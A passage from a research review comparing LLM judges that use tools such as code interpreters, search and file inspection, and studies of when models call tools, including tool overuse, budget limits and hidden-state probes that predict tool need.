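| RewardBench (general) | 79.2 → 78.0 | 87.0 → 86.2 | 80.7 → 81.3 | 93.4 → 90.1 |

Both models improved on competition math in both formats. Gemini also gained 9 points or more on IFEval, where a few lines of Python can check most requirements. Gemini gained little or nothing on IFBench, which includes many requirements that a program cannot check.

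The results for code are surprising, because running a program should help a judge assess it. All four scores fell on both CodeJudgeBench and MBPP-Plus, another set of programming tasks. Findeis and colleagues found large gains on competition code, but their router ran the interpreter in nearly every case, and their ordinary judges scored below chance. In Xu and colleagues' test, the judge had to decide whether to run a check and also write it.

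Useless tool results alone cannot explain Qwen3-8B's drop on IFEval from 57.4% to 34.0%, because a judge that learned nothing from its tool and guessed between two responses would still be right about half the time. But a pointwise judge can give both responses the same score, and Xu and colleagues' training rule counts a pair as correct only if the better response scores higher. If they applied the same rule here, frequent ties or missing scores could push a judge below 50%. In the pairwise format, where the judge must name a winner, Qwen3-8B gained 2.4 points on the same benchmark.

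Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results of untrained Qwen3 models to weak code-writing. But for the 8B model with tools, they found a syntax error rate of only 4.95% and a formatting error rate below 1%, which seem too low to explain a 23-point drop. Their error count leaves out any programs that ran without errors but tested the wrong thing.

Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's loss on RewardBench to the turn limit mentioned earlier, but the prompts may also have contributed. The pairwise prompt they print for use with tools tells the judge to focus strictly on correctness. The version without tools also mentions harmlessness, and RewardBench includes safety pairs in which a refusal is the better response. If the untrained judges received these two prompts, part of the difference comes from the instructions rather than the interpreter.

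### What fixed response pairs can test

A survey by You and colleagues broadened the comparison to five "agentic" judges, which carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict, and three that only reason in text. The agentic group includes TIR-Judge and VerifiAgent, both introduced earlier, and Themis, a reward model built to call outside tools. Agentic Reward Model combines a preference score with checks of correctness, and Multi-Agent Verification adds up the approvals of several verifiers that each examine one aspect of an answer. The survey team took some scores from the original papers and ran the missing tests themselves.

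| Judge | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Text only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Text only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
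| RM-R1 | Text only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

In their survey, You and colleagues conclude that agentic judges have no uniform advantage. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, every agentic judge except TIR-Judge scores below all three text-only judges. TIR-Judge leads on RewardBench and RM-Bench but comes just behind RM-R1 and RRM on JudgeBench. Its JudgeBench placing is doubtful, because Xu and colleagues report a JudgeBench score of 72.0 for the version of TIR-Judge whose other two scores match the survey's. With that score, TIR-Judge would come first on all three benchmarks.

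These judges differ in their underlying models and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of tools. But two of the agentic systems, VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification, run on Qwen3-8B, which Xu and colleagues tested as a plain pairwise judge. The plain judge scored 87.0 on RewardBench, 77.9 on RM-Bench and 67.5 on JudgeBench, higher than either system on every benchmark. The two teams used different prompts, but the gap on JudgeBench is more than 20 points. Adding a checking procedure does not seem to have helped this model.

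Themis scored close to 50% on everything, and Findeis and colleagues got the same result on their own data. They suspect that one cause was Themis's code tool, which needs unit tests that ordinary response pairs don't include. Themis called the tool anyway and got nothing useful back. They also say they may have made a mistake in the setup.

You et al. warn that comparisons on fixed response pairs only partly measure how well a judge seeks evidence. Such a benchmark supplies two texts and a label for the better one. A strong judge can often choose correctly by reasoning about the texts alone, and a tool then adds little. The score also doesn't separate the effects of planning, gathering evidence and deciding when to stop. Tools should matter more when the evidence lies outside the texts.

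### A search tool for claims about code

In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade the reasoning a model writes while working on a coding task. That reasoning often includes claims about how a library or framework behaves, which may be outside the judge's knowledge. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, can search the web to verify any technical claim it meets. It rates the reasoning from 1 to 10, and a second step lowers the rating if the reasoning ignored an ambiguity in the task.

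The researchers then removed the search-based verification and kept the second step. They measured the probability that each version would score a randomly chosen example of correct reasoning higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is 0.5 for a judge that cannot tell them apart.

| Task | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (CoderEval) | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Fixing real software issues (SWE-bench) | 0.64 | 0.48 |
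| Summarizing code (ClassEval) | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Detecting bugs (DebugBench) | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The judge did better with search on all four. The difference was largest on SWE-bench, where the judge could not distinguish good reasoning from bad without search. The paper also reports Somers' D (twice this probability minus 1), which fell on SWE-bench from 0.2799 with search to −0.0376 without it.

The size of the SWE-bench drop is uncertain because that set has only 111 examples, and only 21 of them contain correct reasoning. By a standard approximation, the score of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.07. SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, so a search might find the published fix as well as the documentation. The paper doesn't report how many searches the judge made, so we don't know how many claims it checked or how many it should have checked.

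Li and colleagues also analyzed 1,069 wrong judgments by three earlier evaluation methods that could not look anything up. In about two thirds of these, the evaluator had given incorrect reasoning a high score. That share was 85.4% among cases where the evaluator had failed to ground its assessment in evidence. So without a way to check, these evaluators mostly erred by accepting claims that sounded plausible. GPT-5.2 classified the errors, and the researchers found its diagnosis valid in 61 of the 65 cases they reviewed by hand.

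### Judging agents by inspecting their work

When an agent edits a spreadsheet or a database, the best evidence of success is the finished file or table, which the agent's log may not show fully. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for judges that can inspect such results. It has 516 trajectories, which are records of an agent's attempts, and 155 tasks covering web search, work on files and databases, and office software. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the final state of the computer so the judge can explore it with tools.

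Shi and colleagues ran two models from 2025 as judges, with and without tools. They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of passed work that deserved to pass) with recall (the share of good work that passed). With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 64.5 to 77.3. DeepSeek with tools beat every model that judged without tools, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. GPT-5 mini with tools beat most of those models, but not Gemini.

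These totals give the same weight to each of seven areas, so 24 Word trajectories count as much as 156 from one kind of search task. Weighting the gains by the number of trajectories instead gives about 9.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek. The gains also vary greatly by area. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks but less than 2 on databases.

The benchmark favors tools by design, because Shi and colleagues left out search tasks with short, easily verified answers and chose tasks whose outcomes a judge can inspect. Still, tools did not always help. With tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file-system tasks, although it rose in the two other areas tested. GPT-5 mini's score on one set of search tasks rose from 60.8 to 65.9 in the main setup but fell to 51.1 under ReAct, which requires the model to write out its reasoning before each action.

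#### Fewer false failures, and sometimes more false passes

Much of the improvement came from judges failing fewer successful attempts. On PowerPoint tasks, GPT-5 mini failed 67% of successful attempts without tools and 29% with them. Its rate of passing unsuccessful attempts hardly changed, from 14% to 16%. In one of the paper's examples, a judge without tools says it cannot verify the release date of a technical report, while a judge with a browser opens the report's page and finds a different date.

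With tools, DeepSeek became more lenient on search tasks that require several steps of research. It failed 17% of the good items, down from 49%, but passed 36% of the bad ones, up from 21%. F1 rose from 62.9 to 82.1. The reported rates imply about two good items for every bad one. At that ratio, tools help overall only if passing a bad item is less than about four times as bad as failing a good one. Someone using the judge to keep bad work out might therefore prefer it without tools, despite the much lower F1.

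#### How many steps the judges took

Shi and colleagues limited a DeepSeek judge to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 turns on file-system, PowerPoint, Word and Excel tasks. F1 rose most steeply at low limits and continued to rise as the limit increased, so early turns seem to provide most of the useful evidence. Word and PowerPoint tasks benefited most from longer runs. The limits do not show how many turns the judge used or how many of those were needless.

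Individual runs vary a lot in length. In one, a judge checking a list of dates that an agent had collected from a folder of files was still opening files at step 21 to look for date formats the agent might have missed. Another run ended after four turns.

Letting the judge reason more between calls did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did about equally well with its reasoning mode on or off.

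#### What went wrong in the failed cases

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's wrong verdicts into four kinds: failing to call a tool, calling the wrong one, misreading a result, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. When DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, failing to call a tool accounted for about 4% of the failures on one kind of search task, 12% on the other, 5% on file-system tasks and 6% on database tasks. Calling the wrong tool accounted for 3% or less everywhere. Most failures came after the judge had obtained its evidence. In one, the judge correctly identified all the duplicate files and considered the right reading of the task, but accepted the agent's looser reading as "defensible and consistent".

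The share of omitted calls was higher for PowerPoint (22%) and Excel (20%), but these percentages suggest only about nine failures in total for PowerPoint and five for Excel. The categories are also loose. In the paper's example of a failure to call tools, the run that ended after four turns, the agent never renamed the file it was supposed to rename. The judge searched for the new name, found no such file and concluded that the agent had failed, but the system recorded a pass. The judge had made the decisive check, and the error came afterwards, when the system recorded the verdict.

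The classification covers only wrong verdicts, so it misses cases where the judge skipped a check but happened to be right. It also has no category for needless calls, which often don't change the verdict.

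## Experiments that run each case with and without the tool

To score a model's decisions about when to use a tool, researchers need to know how each case turns out with the tool and without it. Wu and colleagues get these results by running each case with the tool forbidden, required and optional. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a similar experiment with more varied prompts. Both teams studied models that answer questions and do calculations, rather than models acting as judges.

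### Three runs of every case

When the tool is forbidden, the model receives only the question. When the tool is required, the model must call it but writes the search query or formula itself. When the tool is optional, the model receives a description of it and decides whether to call it. Researchers can then compare each decision with the outcomes of the other two runs.

Wu and colleagues report one such comparison for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, answering 500 questions with Perplexity's search engine. They grouped answers into three bands of accuracy (up to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9) and counted a search as helpful if it moved the answer into a higher band.

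| | The model searched | The model did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Search would help | 79 | 94 |
| Search would not help | 65 | 262 |

The model did not search on 94 of the 173 questions where searching turned out to help, and 65 of its 144 searches did not help. Its choices were still better than random, since it searched on 46% of the questions where searching helped and on 20% of the others.

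The design assumes that a model answers the same way when it declines a tool as when it has no tool. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found in *When Tools Get in the Way* that this assumption can be badly wrong. They asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. When they added a tool on a related subject that could not answer the question, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

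Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 99.4% without a tool to 23.4% with one, although it called the tool on only 7.8% of the questions. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected. Paturi and colleagues ran each question once per condition and used a model to score the answers, but neither limitation is likely to explain a 76-point fall.

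Wu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. When a model declines the tool, their software asks it the question again without the tool description. A judge in ordinary use would still have the description in its context, so its verdicts without the tool could be worse than they are in runs that forbid the tool.

### What carries over to judges

The three runs would work for judges too, provided the researchers know the right verdict for each case. A judge also faces much the same decision as a model answering a question, because both must estimate whether they need help. But several differences could change the results.

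Judges may need tools less often than models that answer questions, because a judge only has to decide whether a stated fact is right and doesn't have to produce it. For example, a judge that can place a treaty in the fifteenth century can reject the year 1723 even if it can't give the actual year. But a judge also reads a finished and often confident answer before it decides, which could make it less likely to check a false claim.

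Guessing is also a bigger problem with judges. A model that cannot multiply two 13-digit numbers will almost never guess the product, so one run without the tool is enough to show that it needs the tool. A pairwise judge that guesses will be right about half the time, and a single run would wrongly record those cases as not needing the tool. Researchers would have to run each case without the tool several times to get usable labels.

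Finally, Wu and colleagues have the model decide once, before it answers, whether to use the tool, but a judge may have to make that decision for each of a dozen claims.

### Searching for facts

Wu and colleagues tested six open models and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In their main search task, the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. The score is the share of its claims that are correct. The figures in brackets are the percentage of questions on which the model searched.

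| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30) | 0.81 (61) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56) | 0.88 (51) |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95) | 0.87 (60) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100) | 0.83 (57) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0) | 0.88 (51) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92) | 0.85 (59) |
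| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32) | 0.94 (39) |

Mistral never searched and missed a gain of 0.13, while Llama searched every time, so neither model was deciding case by case. Another table in the paper lists 172 searches for Mistral and 340 for Llama on the same task, so their exact search rates are uncertain.

GPT-OSS-120B was much better at choosing when to search. It searched on 30% of the questions and gained 0.11 of a possible 0.15, whereas the same number of searches on random questions would have gained about 0.05. But it would have scored higher by searching every time. GPT-5.5 had little to gain from searching on average, and its searches brought no measurable improvement.

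The average for GPT-OSS-120B combines gains and losses. Without the tool, 350 of its 500 answers scored 0.9 or less. Requiring it to search with Google moved 44% of these into a higher band and only 2% into a lower one. Of the 150 answers already in the top band, 32% fell out of it.

One of those losses came from a question about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the color and every claim was right. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. These results led the model to write about the club and an American women's team instead of the color, and its score dropped to 0.58.

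Results on the other two search tasks were mixed. On questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 when required to search, and 0.57 when search was optional. On short factual questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, requiring search raised the scores of all six open models by at least 0.25, and they searched on at least 80% of the questions when search was optional. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without search, 0.57 when required to search, and 0.66 when search was optional.

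#### How a model scored the paragraphs

GPT-4o scored the open-ended answers by splitting each one into claims and checking them. It had instructions to search the web "when needed", so the scorer was itself a judge that could choose whether to check. Wu and colleagues do not report how often it searched. If it skipped checks on plausible claims, it may have scored some unaided answers too high.

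The scoring rule may have the opposite effect when a model admits ignorance. An answer with no claims scores 0, so "I don't know" scores the same as an answer whose claims are all false. A model that often refuses will therefore appear to gain more from search.

Three people reviewed GPT-4o's decisions on 100 answers. Two agreed with more than 99% of the decisions, and the third agreed with 92%. Wu and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because the reviewers accepted nearly everything and the third reviewer's objections matched the others' barely more often than chance would predict.

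The findings do not seem to depend on one search engine. With four different engines, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.75 to 0.78 when it had to search and 0.72 or 0.73 when it could choose whether to search.

### Why no policy could reach the hindsight optimum

The hindsight optimum takes the higher of the two scores for every case, so part of it comes from chance. Suppose search had no effect at all, and a model had an 85% chance of getting each question right in either run. Taking the better of two independent runs would give an accuracy of

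1 − 0.15² = 0.9775

The optimum would then appear to be almost 13 points above the model, although no choice about searching could improve its accuracy.

The real inflation is probably smaller, since the two runs are not independent and most scores are the share of claims that are correct. But GPT-5.5 ran at temperature 1, where a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This variation could explain much of the gap between its 0.86 and the optimum of 0.94.

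The open models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their answers. Scores can still vary by chance, because adding search results to a prompt changes the wording of the answer even when the results are useless, and GPT-4o may score similar claims differently. So some of the 32% of good answers that got worse might also have scored lower after an irrelevant change to the prompt.

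A second run with the tool forbidden and the prompt slightly reworded would help to measure this. Researchers could then calculate how far the hindsight optimum exceeds the better of the two runs without the tool. Wu and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

### A calculator that is always right

Search results can mislead, but a calculator returns the right answer to whatever expression it receives. Wu and colleagues tested its use on three arithmetic tasks: word problems, multiplication and squaring. A program scored the answers by exact match. The word problems come from GSM-Hard, which replaces the small numbers in grade-school problems with large ones. The multiplication problems have two or more factors, and the squaring problems use numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Each table cell gives the model's score without the calculator, when it had to use the calculator, and when it could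 choose.

| Model | Word problems | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.62 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
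| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.66 / 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

With a calculator, most models became nearly perfect on products and squares, where the question already contains the expression to enter. On word problems, requiring the calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven models. A calculator cannot detect that a model has set up the problem wrongly. With the calculator, Llama corrected its answers to 10 word problems but got 219 wrong that it had answered correctly without the tool.

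Mistral's choices on the 1,000 squares were no better than random. It called the calculator on 351 (54%) of the 656 squares where the calculator would have given it the right answer, and on 204 (59%) of the other 344, where a call did not help. Its score of 0.35 therefore reflects many skipped calls.

GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the products, although it got 99% of them right without it. By the formula for a single claim, even a perfect tool can add only about 0.01 here. The calculator was free, but each call takes time and adds text for the model to process, so whether the calls were needless depends on whether the gain is worth the extra time and text.

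Across the seven models and six tasks, letting the model choose whether to call the tool scored higher than both fixed policies in only 3 of 42 comparisons, by at most 0.04. In many of the others, it tied with compulsory use because the model called the tool in almost every case. Letting the model choose did sometimes reduce the number of calls. On real users' questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.87, the same as with compulsory search, while searching on only 32% of them.

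### Calls on a budget

Wu and colleagues also told the models that tool calls cost money. The model had an imaginary $10,000 for all the questions in a task. At $25 a call, for example, it could search on 400 of the 500 names. Before each question, the prompt gave the price per call, the number of questions already answered and the number of calls made.

When the prompt also stated how many calls were left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to its limit, while Gemma and Qwen3-30B Instruct often overspent even at prices above $50. When the models had to work out the remaining calls themselves, none kept its spending under control.

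The models were also poor at saving calls for the questions where search helped most. Three models sometimes picked the single most useful search under the tightest budgets, but they did not keep this up when they had more calls to allocate.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each one sees a single question at a time, while the optimum is calculated with the gains on all 500 known in advance. Exceeding the stated limit is clearer evidence of a fault, since staying within it requires no knowledge of future questions.

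The real prices were low. Wu and colleagues give two figures for GPT-5.5's searches over the whole task of 500 names, $0.94 and $5.80, and do not clearly explain the difference. GPT-5.5 made about 160 searches, so each one cost between 0.6 and 3.6 cents. At the earlier figure of $2 for a wrong verdict, a search has to improve accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points to be worth its price.

### Prompts that discourage tool use

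The experiment in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses a benchmark called When2Tool. Its main part has 2,250 test tasks of 15 kinds, such as doing arithmetic, looking up a date or predicting what a short program will print. The tools run locally, and the answers all have an exact form, so a program scores them. The hardest lookup tasks ask about invented events, which no model can have seen in training. The experiment tests six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

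By default, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482. The researchers describe this as overuse, but the smaller model may have needed many of its calls. Without tools, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37% of the easy tasks in the full benchmark, while Llama 3.3 70B solved 75%. Llama's average of about two calls per easy task is therefore better evidence of needless calling, although some lookup tasks require two calls, one to find a document and another to read it.

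The researchers then changed the instructions. Telling Qwen3-14B to use tools "only if necessary" barely reduced its calls, from 2,211 to 2,175. Telling it that tools were expensive and that it should use them sparingly reduced them to 1,020, but accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

Averaged over the six models, the "expensive" prompt removed 0.55 calls per easy task, where the models needed tools less, and 0.35 per hard task. But the models also dropped many calls they needed, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by 11 points. The effect varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B made about a fifth fewer calls under this prompt and became slightly more accurate.

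Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting reduced needless calls in the Qwen models, but it also prevented some needed ones. In the Llama models it stopped nearly all tool use. They wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. In the call counts alone, this failure looks the same as a decision not to use tools.

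### Reading need from hidden states

Both teams also tried to predict need from a model's hidden states. The method has three steps:

1. Run each task without the tool and label it 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds.
2. Feed the task to the model and record the hidden state at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the recorded numbers, and test it on tasks left out of the training.

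The When2Tool researchers use a linear classifier, often called a probe. It gives each number in the hidden state h a weight, adds the products and converts the total into a probability:

p(need) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-14B, h contains 209,920 numbers because the researchers join the states of all the model's layers. They train the probe on 900 tasks and penalize large weights to keep it from memorizing the examples.

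A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Across the six models, the probes score 0.89 to 0.96. Within each difficulty level they score 0.83 to 0.96, so they are not merely separating easy tasks from hard ones.

Wu and colleagues got lower scores on the same measure. Their estimators of need use only the last layer and can combine its values in more complex ways than a weighted sum. On the three search tasks, the estimators scored between 0.50 and 0.88, depending on the model and task. Real users' questions were the hardest, with no model scoring above 0.67. Need is probably harder to predict for these questions because they don't divide into trivial sums and questions about invented treaties.

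The utility estimators scored lower than the need estimators in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adding a description of the tool to the prompt did not reliably help.

#### Using the prediction to decide

On the 500 names, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's own decisions about calling the tool with estimates of how much each question needed it. With a budget of calls for 40% of the questions, this raised Qwen3-30B Instruct's score from 0.74 to 0.78 and Gemma's from 0.67 to 0.71. Part of the advantage comes from the procedure, because the estimator ranks all 500 questions before using the budget, while the model's own calls count in the order it makes them.

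Choosing when to call a tool based on need can also lower a model's score. Mistral's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43 when the need estimator decided which word problems went to the calculator. The estimator was meant to pick out problems that Mistral could not solve alone, but Mistral used the calculator so badly that it often did worse with the tool than without it.

When2Tool turns the probe's prediction into the first sentence of the model's reply, which says either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there. Averaged over the six models, this removed 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The "expensive" prompt removed about as many calls, 0.46 per task, but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

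These averages include a loss of almost 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate and made about a third fewer calls, but its results hardly changed when the researchers moved the probe's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. So starting its reply with either sentence seems to have helped, regardless of what the probe predicted.

### Does the model know when it needs a tool?

When2Tool concludes that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on that knowledge. Its probes show that a model's hidden states contain information that predicts failure before the model starts to answer. It is less clear whether that information is about the model's own abilities or just about the task.

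A hidden state represents the text that the model has read, including whether it contains large numbers or asks for a hash (a scrambled code that a program computes from a text). After 900 labeled examples, a classifier could learn that this model usually fails on trillion-scale multiplication. The information about failure would then be in the classifier, and the hidden state would only describe the question. Someone who had studied the model's past mistakes could make the same prediction by reading the question.

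Some evidence suggests that the probe for need detects more than the wording of the task. The researchers trained a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. At one threshold, both probes allowed about 0.46 calls per task, and accuracy was 84.8% with the probe for need and 82.2% with the probe for difficulty. But the second probe had a third fewer training examples and none of medium difficulty, and the researchers say they have not ruled out superficial signs of difficulty as an explanation.

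Wu and colleagues compared their need estimator, which uses hidden states, with T5-large, a much smaller language model that they trained to predict need from the question alone. Decisions based on hidden states scored 0.02 to 0.12 higher across all six open models. This suggests that the hidden states contain useful information that T5 missed, though it could be just a better understanding of the question. The comparison also comes from the table whose call counts for Mistral and Llama conflict with the main results.

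A stronger test would try to predict one model's failures from the hidden states of another model of similar ability. If this worked as well as using the first model's own hidden states, the signal would mostly be about the question. If the model's own states worked clearly better, they would more likely contain information about what that model can do.

To test whether the When2Tool probe generalizes, the researchers trained it on three of the five kinds of task in a group and tested it on all five, including the three used in training. In a harder test, they applied the probe to six sets of ordinary questions without retraining it. It scored between 0.67 and 0.80, well above chance but below its results on the benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, the probe also led to better decisions than asking the model whether it could manage without tools.

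Hidden states also depend on which tools are available. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that kept a request the same but deleted the tool needed for it. The researchers then tried to predict which replacement tool the model would choose, once from its last-layer state before the deletion and once from its state afterward. In 21 cases only one of the two predictions was right, and in 18 of those it was the one based on the state after the deletion. A probe trained with one set of tools may therefore need retraining when the set changes.

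Even if the signal does concern the model's own abilities, it may not affect the model's tool calls. A probe shows only that an outside program can extract the signal from the hidden state. To test whether the signal affects the calls, researchers would have to change the part of the hidden state that carries it and see whether the calls change. The When2Tool method doesn't test this, because it adds a sentence to the reply, and the model could follow that sentence without having any information about whether it needs the tool.

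Someone building a judge may not need to settle any of this, because a prediction that works is useful whatever it is based on. The builder does need access to the judge's hidden states, which is why Wu and colleagues trained their estimators for the six open models but not for GPT-5.5. The builder also needs several hundred cases with known verdicts to label where the judge fails. Neither team trained a probe on a model while it was judging, so it is not known whether the signal is as clear when the prompt contains two long answers instead of a single short question.

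## Experiments on needless calls, their causes and their cost

Many of the calls in the paired runs brought no improvement. Other researchers have measured how often models make such calls, looked for the causes and tried to train models not to make them. They mostly studied models that solve math problems or answer questions, so their results apply only indirectly to judges.

### An early measure of overuse

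Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define tool overuse as relying on a tool when the model could have completed the task from its own knowledge. To measure it, they run each question once without tools and once with tools optional. If α is the share of questions the model gets right without tools, and β is the share of those on which it makes at least one call when it can, the overuse rate is

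O = α × β

The experiments tested two small open models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a Python interpreter available. The prompt told both models to use tools only when necessary, but Llama 3.1 8B called the interpreter needlessly on 66.2% of the problems and Mistral 7B on 30.3%. Much of the difference comes from α, the share of problems a model can solve alone, which was about 82% for Llama and 51% for Mistral. Of the problems they could solve alone, Llama called the interpreter on roughly 80% and Mistral on roughly 60%.

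The team also tested XAgent and AgentGPT, two agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT models, on 50 problems that GPT-4o had solved without tools. XAgent used its file system 35 times, Python 7 times and its user interface twice. AgentGPT used Python 16 times. In one example, AgentGPT called a code-writing tool after it had the answer. Both systems took about ten times as long as GPT alone. Tool calls can't explain all of the extra time, because AgentGPT made no call on at least 34 of the 50 problems. Its planning steps probably took much of the time.

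As a remedy, Qian and colleagues built a training set of questions that mix steps a model handles well with steps that need a tool. One question might combine a stable fact with one that changes every month. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool and justified each choice. The researchers then trained five Llama and Mistral models on this set.

On GSM8K, the overuse rate fell to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.8% for Mistral 7B, with no loss of accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, Llama's rate fell only from 35.6% to 35.2%. The paper's main figures are 24% fewer calls and 37% better performance, averaged over math, changing facts and vague requests. The largest improvements came on vague requests, where the "tool" is a question to the user and four of the five models asked more questions after training. On math, four models gained between 1.75 and 5.5 points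 and the fifth lost 6.25.

The definition relies on a single run without tools, so a lucky answer counts as proof that the model didn't need help, as it does with judges that guess. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem on its own but always used a calculator, its overuse rate would be about 80%, even though a perfect calculator would raise its accuracy on every problem from 80% to 100%. The definition also covers only questions the model can answer without tools, so it leaves out calls to tools that can't help with the other questions. More recent experiments repeat the runs, include such tools and test larger models.

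### Redundant calls in newer models

Zeng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on GSM8K. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least half of these attempts were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then made eight more attempts with a Python interpreter available.

| Models | Accuracy on simple problems, without → with the interpreter | Calls per simple problem | Calls per complex problem |
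|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models from 2025 | 93.2 → 86.4 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Four models trained to reason with tools | 93.2 → 89.9 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Six general open models | 95.8 → 81.3 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models called the interpreter almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones. It raised the leading models' accuracy by almost 30 points on complex problems but was associated with lower accuracy on simple ones.

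The calls may not have caused all of that loss, since Paturi and colleagues found that having a tool available can make answers worse even when the model never calls it. GLM-4.6 lost 5 points on simple problems while making only 0.09 calls per problem. At most 9% of the problems therefore involved a call, and more than half of those would have had to go from right to wrong for the calls to explain the whole loss. SimpleTIR-7B made far more calls, 1.20 per problem, but gained 7 points.

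The way problems were sorted also exaggerates the loss. The same eight runs determine whether a problem is "simple" and supply the score without tools, so lucky runs inflate that score. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 959 of the 1,319 grade-school problems were classed as complex, which suggests a fault in the setup, such as answers the scoring program couldn't read.

### Two proposed causes

Zeng and colleagues' first proposed cause of needless calls is that models misjudge what they know. The researchers had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools and measured its knowledge of the problem by the share of right answers. If models called tools according to need, they would call them less often as that share rose, but the rate of calls stayed roughly level.

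Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it solved without tools more than 90% of the time. It often made no calls on problems it almost never solved. The 2.2 average is uncertain, because another table in the paper lists only 0.56 calls per simple problem.

These results show that the model's rate of tool calls doesn't vary with its ability to answer without them. The researchers inferred from this behavior that the model underestimates its knowledge, but the results don't establish that. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* offers another explanation, that the model's hidden states contain the relevant information but its decisions fail to use it. Either explanation would produce the same flat call rate.

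To correct the supposed misjudgment, the team trained models on pairs of solutions to the same problem, teaching them to prefer the one with fewer calls. ReTool-32B then made 82.8% fewer calls and became 3 points more accurate. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and gained 1 point overall, though it lost 10 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a high-school math competition. These results don't settle which account is right, because this training could reduce a model's calls whether or not it had misjudged what it knew.

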